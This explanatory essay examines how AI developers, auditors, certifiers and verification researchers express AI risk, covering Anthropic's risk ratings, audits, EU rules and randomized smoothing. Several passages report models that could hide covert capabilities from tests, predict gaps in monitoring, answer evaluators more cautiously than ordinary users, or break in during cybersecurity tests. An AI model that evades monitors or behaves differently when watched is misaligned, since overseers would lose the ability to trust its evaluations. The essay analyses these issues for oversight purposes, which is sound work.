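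Claim 1 does not appear in the table, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if it were false. The claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Its evidence is that the models do badly on tests of skills such as complex reasoning without writing it down. If the claim is true, a seriously misaligned model would probably have shown signs of misalignment by now. Otherwise, the absence of such signs is much weaker evidence of safety. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the tests, because a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and hide them.

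Claim 5 rests largely on the idea that a model would probably have to try many times to do catastrophic damage, and Anthropic would only have to catch it once. The accumulation formula from the previous section shows why this could work. If monitors independently catch just 5% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one of 60 is about 95%. But if the monitors can't detect a particular kind of attempt, they will miss all 60.

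According to the August report, one monitor checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the most common coding tools might do something with serious effects. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. These measurements are useful, but using them to justify the word "likely" still requires a judgement about whether a misaligned model would act where it is monitored. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. thezvi points to the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic found only by searching its old records.

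### Why the words can't be multiplied

The formula for risk calls for multiplication, and multiplying words gives a very wide range of answers. Suppose "low" means anything from 0.1% to 10%. The smallest possible product of three "low" factors is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. The largest is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Each factor could be off by a multiple of 100, and the product by a multiple of a million. Few people would lose sleep over a one-in-a-billion chance of global catastrophe, but many would want a company to stop if the chance were one in a thousand.

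It isn't even clear which word describes the product. For known misalignment, the probability that it exists is close to 1, and the other two factors, the expected harm and the share not prevented, are both "low". If the harm is measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe, the product is between one in a million and one in a hundred. One in a hundred is still "low" by the definition above, but one in a million is far below it. Two careful readers could therefore accept all of Anthropic's ratings and still disagree about the overall risk.

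Each factor must also be judged assuming the earlier ones have already happened. thezvi makes this objection to Claim 6. If a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, Anthropic's checks have already failed once, so its safeguards are probably worse than they look today. Anthropic says only "somewhat likely" here, which suggests that it sees the problem. Multiplying the risk by the safeguards' ordinary failure rate would give too low a figure.

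Claim 3 has a similar difficulty. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, none of which gets that far by itself:

- Experience with earlier models makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The way the company trained the current models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The tests of the models' behaviour make it "unlikely".

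Combining them into something stronger is reasonable if they are independent. Say that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that each line of evidence would bring a reader down to that figure from 50%. The odds are then 1 to 4 for "unlikely" and 7 to 13 for "somewhat unlikely", and multiplying them gives

1/4 × 1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 ≈ 0.018

which is a probability of about 1.8%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that none of the four lines of evidence would then be worth anything. The probability becomes

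0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 6.6%

One shared assumption more than triples the answer. The inputs are invented, and a different starting point would change the result. But because the inputs are stated as numbers, a critic can at least say which one is wrong.

In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, this alone makes the overall rating at least "low". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still support "very low". Anthropic may have used "low" loosely in Claim 8, as it did in February when it applied the word to all four dangers, but readers can't check. thezvi leans towards "medium" and says that "very low" would be misleading at best.

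### The 2026 change of policy

Anthropic began rating overall risk in this way because its earlier approach had become difficult to apply. Under the if-then commitments in its September 2023 policy, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Its assessors therefore had to decide whether each model had crossed each threshold.

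In biology, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, because a real attacker needs more than book knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It had similar difficulty with automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

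Anthropic also cited governments' slow action on AI safety and the possibility that it could not meet the policy's highest security requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. It keeps capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the industry, the standard at each threshold is now a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

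Critics objected to losing the firm commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Later events gave this complaint some support. In May Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. thezvi accepts that a developer must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, and he thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far. But he argues that changing a rule should be much harder, especially when a model is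 about to cross it.

Knowing a model's overall risk is more useful than knowing whether it crosses a capability threshold, because a powerful model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. But an outsider with access to the model can repeat a capability test and show that the developer's result was wrong, while no comparable test exists for a rating of "low" risk.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's original policy within months of its announcement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's uses "critical capability levels". In August 2026 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule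 out" tells the public less about likelihood than "low" does, because it applies whether a company sees a 2% or a 60% chance of the capability. It also describes only what the model might be able to do, whereas Anthropic's rating is meant to include whether the model would do it and whether anyone would stop it. But people are unlikely to mistake "cannot rule out" for a measurement, since a company that uses it is plainly admitting that it doesn't know.

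### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a developer's description of a risk. METR reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "very low". METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found a gap in the reasoning as well, because AI could speed up research by a large and dangerous amount long before automating it completely.

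METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. By the time of the review, METR also had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but the evidence in the report was not a good reason to trust it.

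METR published its original review together with an updated one, which anticipated the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It recommended that people read the original. By August, Anthropic had raised its own risk rating for automated R&D from "very low" to "low". A news report carried by Webull adds that the company was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

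METR also reviewed the August section on misalignment, under tighter conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A right of veto matters even when unused, because the public would never see a review the company had blocked.

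### How the press reported one word

Most of the coverage in August led with the change in the misalignment rating. Axios accurately reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" and gave the cybersecurity incidents as the reason. But in February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had described the company's view of the risk as "low, but not negligible", without the "very". Readers who remembered that story may have been puzzled to read in August that the risk had risen to "low".

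Other outlets got the danger itself wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) divided the risks in the report into catastrophic harms and "smaller hazards". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated this division and put the new "low" rating in the second category, which made the danger seem much milder. The rating actually concerns catastrophic harm, and misalignment is the first threat in Anthropic's report. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, stated that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of the risks, whereas the company had told Axios that the model was one of many experimental versions it never intended to release.

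The Next Web gave the fullest account of Anthropic's reasoning, including the company's view that "very low" was probably still justified. But the article called the rating a "number" that Anthropic had raised.

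## Certificates and audits issued by institutions

When Anthropic calls a risk "low", the public has to trust the company's judgement of its own models. In a certification or audit, someone outside the company examines the evidence and gives a verdict, usually yes or no. But several people make debatable decisions to reach that verdict, and hardly any of those decisions appear on the certificate.

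### The life of a certificate

Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot wants a certificate to show to hospitals. A committee first has to write a standard, which means deciding which harms count. If the standard covers overdoses but omits missed emergencies, a chatbot that overlooks heart attacks can pass. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by academic and industry specialists, argues that governments are better placed than standards committees to decide what certification should achieve. Without agreed aims, assessors don't know what to look for and buyers can't compare certificates.

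The maker then hires a certifier whose competence has been checked by an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The accreditor can examine the certifier's staff and procedures. But AI certification is too new for anyone to check decades of verdicts and see which certifiers were usually right.

The certifier nearly always gathers evidence from a sample. Suppose the standard requires a doctor to approve every update to the chatbot, and the maker skips this step for 5% of updates. An auditor who checks 20 updates at random has a 36% chance of finding no skipped approvals (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The hospital sees the same certificate whether the auditor checked 20 updates or 200.

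Someone also has to decide how to count ambiguous results. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have fulfilled the request. This is a sensible precaution, but it reflects a view that underestimating a model's capabilities is worse than overestimating them, and a reader could easily mistake it for a technical detail.

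Under the usual rules for certifying management systems, a company must correct major faults before it gets its certificate, but it only needs a plan to correct minor ones. Two auditors with identical records could therefore reach different verdicts if one considered the skipped approvals minor and the other considered them major. A chatbot that barely passes also gets the same certificate as one that passes easily.

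The maker can now display a certification mark on its home page, usually without the certification's scope or date. Patients may assume the certifier checked far more than it did.

Finally, the certificate expires, or the certifier withdraws it. Management-system certificates usually last three years, with a smaller check each year. If the maker updates the chatbot weekly, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that would have made it fail the original check, the chance of a year without such a fault is about 35% (0.98⁵²). Somebody has to decide which updates are big enough to need a new assessment, and the maker usually knows about the updates first.

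### CE marking under the EU AI Act

A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets the European Union's requirements. The mark has appeared on toys and machinery for decades, and the EU's AI Act extends it to "high-risk" AI systems. Before attaching the mark, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

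In many cases the maker may do this check itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out three routes:

- Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves if they have fully applied the official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that an EU country has authorised.
- Makers of stand-alone systems in seven other areas, including hiring, education and credit, assess themselves.
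- Makers of products that already fall under EU safety laws follow the procedures in those laws, with the AI requirements added.

The medical chatbot could take the last route if regulators class it as a medical device, and it might then need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. A system that rejects thousands of job applicants a day would not need one. Buyers can tell whether a notified body took part because its identification number follows the CE mark. The maker generally chooses the notified body, but a public authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum services.

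The risk management rules in the 2024 text of the EU AI Act leave the most important judgement to the maker, which must reduce risks until it judges what remains to be "acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit, so two makers could accept very different error rates and attach the same CE mark.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception is reasonable, since such a system would otherwise need constant reassessment, but a maker who describes the planned changes broadly can go longer without a new assessment.

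The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the seven self-assessed areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

Most of these systems don't have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines and entered into force six days before the main one. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Until the new dates, the lack of a CE mark doesn't necessarily mean that a hiring system failed an assessment. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission's online text doesn't yet include the changes, so some details of the three routes may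 differ.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike CE marking, which applies to a particular system, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation responsible for the system. The assessor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and corrects the problems it finds. The standard lists 38 controls, or recommended safeguards, and a company may leave some out if it explains why. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

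A hospital and a bank can use the same flexible standard, but the certificate doesn't show what the organisation was trying to achieve. The Certification Working Group complained that early drafts of management standards for AI covered how organisations make decisions without making clear whether the goal was safety, efficiency or profit.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, four months before the long lapse in its weapons filters on the contractor platforms began. A customer who took the certificate as evidence that the filters were running everywhere would have been wrong for almost a year. The lapse doesn't prove that the certifier made a mistake, because a management system should help a company find and correct its faults, and Anthropic eventually found this one and published it.

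A company that sells hiring software could easily hold both kinds of assurance. An independent certifier would have checked its procedures, but only the company would have checked the product.

### Outside audits of frontier developers

In the United States, the main promise of outside checks on frontier developers is a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally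 binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The first deadlines were announced on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits each company to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies must have minimum internal standards for their controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

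The companies will write the standards themselves, and the auditors will, oddly, start work a month before those standards are due. The auditor's job has also changed since September, when it was to assess whether a company's controls work. An auditor could do that largely by reading records and interviewing staff. The job described in December, monitoring model safety, would also require testing the models.

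*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the companies also promised to monitor their models around "critical areas", which nobody has defined. The reported terms don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what access the auditor gets, whether the findings will be public, or what happens if they are bad. A company could therefore keep every promise with a superficial audit.

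The accord's supporters present it as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do, and the text mentions the possibility of turning its steps into law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, was sceptical of trusting self-policing so much when models had recently been involved in hacking incidents. That worry seems justified while the companies control the standards and choose the auditor.

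Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to do so. A legal duty makes it much harder for a company to drop the audits when they become inconvenient. But an annual audit could mean three weeks with one model or several months inside the whole company, and the public needs to know which.

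### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. They don't rate the developer's safety, so an auditor could report with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
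| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; can question several versions of a model with safety filters on or off, and sees a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months; sees some of the model's internal workings, safety documents and incident records, and interviews staff | We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure this time | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
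| 3: High | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any process or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; several parties colluding |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

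Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody has said which level the auditors hired under the accord will aim for.

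The four example conclusions are much more informative than "certified safe". The level 1 example, for instance, includes how long the auditor looked and what they looked for. But none of the four contains a probability of harm. Even at level 4, the auditor is very sure only that the company obeyed certain restrictions, and somebody else has to judge whether obeying them makes a disaster unlikely.

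An audit can be right about what it covered and still be misleading about the company as a whole. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model that only its own staff use. It might relax a filter after the audit, or protect its public product well while leaving the model's files easy to steal. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when a customer connects it to other software. In the case of Anthropic's filter problem, an auditor who tested only the company's public products would have had no reason to notice the contractor platforms. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

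They also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts. A hospital would then know much better whether the chatbot's last assessment still applied than it would with a three-year certificate.

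Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI systems and could gain business if audits became standard, so some caution about their enthusiasm is reasonable. Still, they are unusually frank about what each level would miss, which a firm that only wanted to sell audits would probably leave out.

### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but doesn't certify them. The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which uses the institute's original name, states that the evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that the institute takes no responsibility for release decisions. A company can truthfully advertise that the institute has tested its model, but this does not mean that the institute has approved it.

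The institute therefore publishes results that are much narrower than a verdict. For example, it reports how often Mythos 5 attempted an attack in a particular set of scenarios. These results are more useful to an expert than a verdict because the expert can see what the institute tested and argue about the method.

Government testers may still depend on the developer's cooperation. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for either decision, but it controlled the evaluators' access in both cases.

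The American arrangement is voluntary too. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the arrangement doesn't let the government approve or block a launch. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. If a developer announces that its model has been through this review, the public can't find out what the reviewers looked for.

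The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena argues that these powers aren't enough, because developers largely decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Developers would remain free to choose, but would have to record what they chose and why. Outsiders could then see whether one company regularly stopped testing earlier than its rivals.

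### The case for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in an essay in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Hassabis argued AI is improving so quickly that testing has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

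Speed is a good argument for such a body, because specialists could change a test within weeks of discovering a new danger, while a law or an international standard can take years. A shared body would also give every developer the same tests, so buyers could compare results, and would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient assessor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a different model from finance, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Their version would supervise AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. This would leave room for competing auditors with different methods, but a weak auditor could do a lot of damage before the board noticed.

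Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, supports outside evaluation but thinks it can't change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The comparison with FINRA supports this point, because FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and most firms that deal in securities with the American public have to belong to it. An AI body that developers could ignore or leave would have little of that power, however good its tests were.

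### Methods that lag behind the models

A new institution would also inherit the weaknesses of existing tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard defines a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. They also need a team with the same range of expertise as the developers, because they can't audit a job that nobody on the team understands.

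Even a good audit team might be too slow. By the time Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology ended, newer models had already surpassed the ones it tested. A level 2 audit takes months, so its conclusions may describe a model that most customers have already stopped using.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, which makes the effect harder to detect. If a chatbot gives auditors more careful answers than it gives patients, it will look safer in an audit than it is in use.

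Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both real conversations, which are the best evidence of how often known failures occur, and deliberate testing, which can uncover dangers that no customer has encountered yet.

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says that many commercial evaluations omit basic measurements, such as how much a model's answers to prompts vary. Without that measurement, an assessor can't tell whether a pass was typical or lucky.

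### Dependence on developers

Auditors need a developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. Amodei's proposal, published in September 2026, would give outside evaluators about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams have, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This would be a clear improvement on METR's August review, which Anthropic had the right to veto.

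Critics quoted by Krywko still see two problems. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Edwards and Chiodo worry that evaluators who work in the same office as the staff will start to adopt their views. Chiodo describes auditors going for drinks with employees on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Moving the auditors out of the office would reduce this danger but also cut them off from the informal conversations in which they might learn most.

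Outside evaluators can have personal ties to AI companies even when they don't share an office. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models is married to a member of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, says that the board member joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. These ties don't show that anyone softened a finding. Banning all such ties might exclude most of the people who understand the models, because the field is so small.

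Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit should be easier to deal with. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but a commercial auditor hired under the accord will presumably be paid by the company it audits, and may want to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't look for an auditor who will accept easier terms. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. The money could come from a shared fund, which would let an auditor report problems without losing a customer. But the auditor would still need access to the developer's systems, and only a legal right of access would prevent the developer from refusing.

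## Mathematical proofs as safety certificates

The reliability of an audit depends on the auditor's judgement and access to the system. A mathematical proof requires less trust in people, because anyone who has the proof and a copy of the system can have a computer check every step.

When machine learning researchers call a model "certified", they usually mean somebody has proved that its answer stays the same if the input changes by less than a stated amount. No certification body is involved. "Provably safe" is looser and can refer to a proof of any property the speaker associates with safety, so readers have to ask which property was proved.

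### Proving a property for every input

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, a study of how people react to a mathematically verified financial adviser, give an example. Part of their property is that the adviser offers every risk-averse client a low-risk portfolio:

for every client x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

Here f is the program that chooses the portfolio, and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". To check the property, an engineer uses a program called a solver to look for a counterexample, which would be a risk-averse client whose portfolio is not low-risk. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

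Suppose the adviser asks for a risk tolerance score t, from 0 to 10, and the number of years h, from 0 to 40, until the client needs the money. A very small neural network then sets the percentage to invest in shares:

5t + max(0, h − 20)

Clients count as risk-averse if they score 3 or less, and a portfolio counts as low-risk if it has at most 30% in shares. The solver splits the "max" into two cases. If h is 20 or less, a risk-averse client gets 5t percent in shares, which is at most 15%. If h is more than 20, the client gets 5t + h − 20, which can reach 15 + 20 = 35%. The property is therefore false, and the solver can return t = 3 and h = 40 as a counterexample. If the developer halves the effect of the extra years, a risk-averse client gets at most 25%, and the solver proves the property for all such clients.

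About 1 in 160 combinations of t and h breaks the original rule, so a tester who tried 100 clients at random would miss the fault more than half the time.

Real networks are much harder to check, because each "max" can double the number of cases. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to prove a true property. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a language model with a few billion parameters is far too big to verify. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can also be wrong about the real program.

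Tausch and colleagues say that verification offers "an absolute level of reliability", but this is true only of the property being verified. An adviser would still pass if it kept every risk-averse client's savings in cash for 40 years, or if its questionnaire misclassified risk-averse clients as risk-tolerant.

### Randomized smoothing

Altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can often change an image classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing is a way to guarantee that alterations up to a certain size won't change the answer. Two earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for the method, and Cohen and colleagues worked out the strongest one it can give.

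Imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of moles into "harmless" and "see a doctor". The smoothed version makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each one, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If the top answer has a probability of at least p, and p is more than a half, no alteration smaller than the radius R can change the majority answer:

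R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is

R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

The formula comes from considering the worst classifier that could have produced the same p. An alteration of size d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and lies directly across the cloud's path, and the top answer's share falls to

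Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, an alteration of size 1 could cut the share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. An alteration of size 1.16 could cut it to 50%, so the guarantee does not cover larger alterations.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A radius of 1.16 covers an attack that changes 1,000 values by about 9 levels each, out of 255. But brightening a whole 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph by one level, which nobody would notice, is an alteration of about 1.5, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

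Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and took a lower confidence bound on p, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. At that confidence, the 0.99 in the example would need only 688 copies if they all got the same answer. If a company certified a million photographs this way, up to about 1,000 of the certificates could be false on average. Although the theorem is certain, each certificate relies on a statistical estimate. That estimate is unusually trustworthy because the certifier generates the noise and so knows that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution.

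Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 1 classified 57% of pictures correctly, but only 37% were both correct and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that ran the original without the noise to save time would lose the guarantee.

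Even a valid certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer would earn a certificate each time. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cancerous mole before the classifier receives it, the classifier may certify the answer "harmless". Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but fear that users will take "certified" to mean secure and drop their other defences.

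### How far the certificates reach for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that bell-curve noise is not well defined for text, because a word such as "aspirin" cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers have tried masking words at random instead. This can support a guarantee against a limited number of changed words, but an attacker can rewrite the whole question. *CluCERT* (2025), which proposes a method that needs less computation, describes the use of smoothing on text as still limited and repeated runs of a language model as computationally demanding.

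*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that answer questions about pictures, including against recent attacks that use altered images to get past a model's safety training. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the question. The usual method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples for each input, so the researchers studied how much of the guarantee remains with fewer samples.

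Long conversations weaken a guarantee further. If each turn is certified safe with 95% probability, multiplying those probabilities gives only 36% for a 20-turn conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains better bounds by grouping similar conversation states, then separately certifying safety within each group and in moves between groups. But the bounds apply only if the attacker's changes stay within a fixed distance in the model's numerical representation of the text. A patient who describes the same symptoms in completely different words may be well outside that distance.

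### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

All of these certificates concern a model's outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about how those outputs affect the world. They argue that testing can't provide such guarantees, and give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

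"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, checkable by others, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to one in a million per day, and the verifier would have to prove that the AI's doses keep the risk within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept proven limits on probability, such as this one, as well as yes-or-no proofs. Ideally, they would have the public help decide how much risk is acceptable.

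They admit that proving a chatbot safe is much harder. Whether its advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An engineer could substitute a rule that is easier to define, such as "tell anyone with chest pain to see a doctor", but a chatbot could follow that rule and still give terrible advice.

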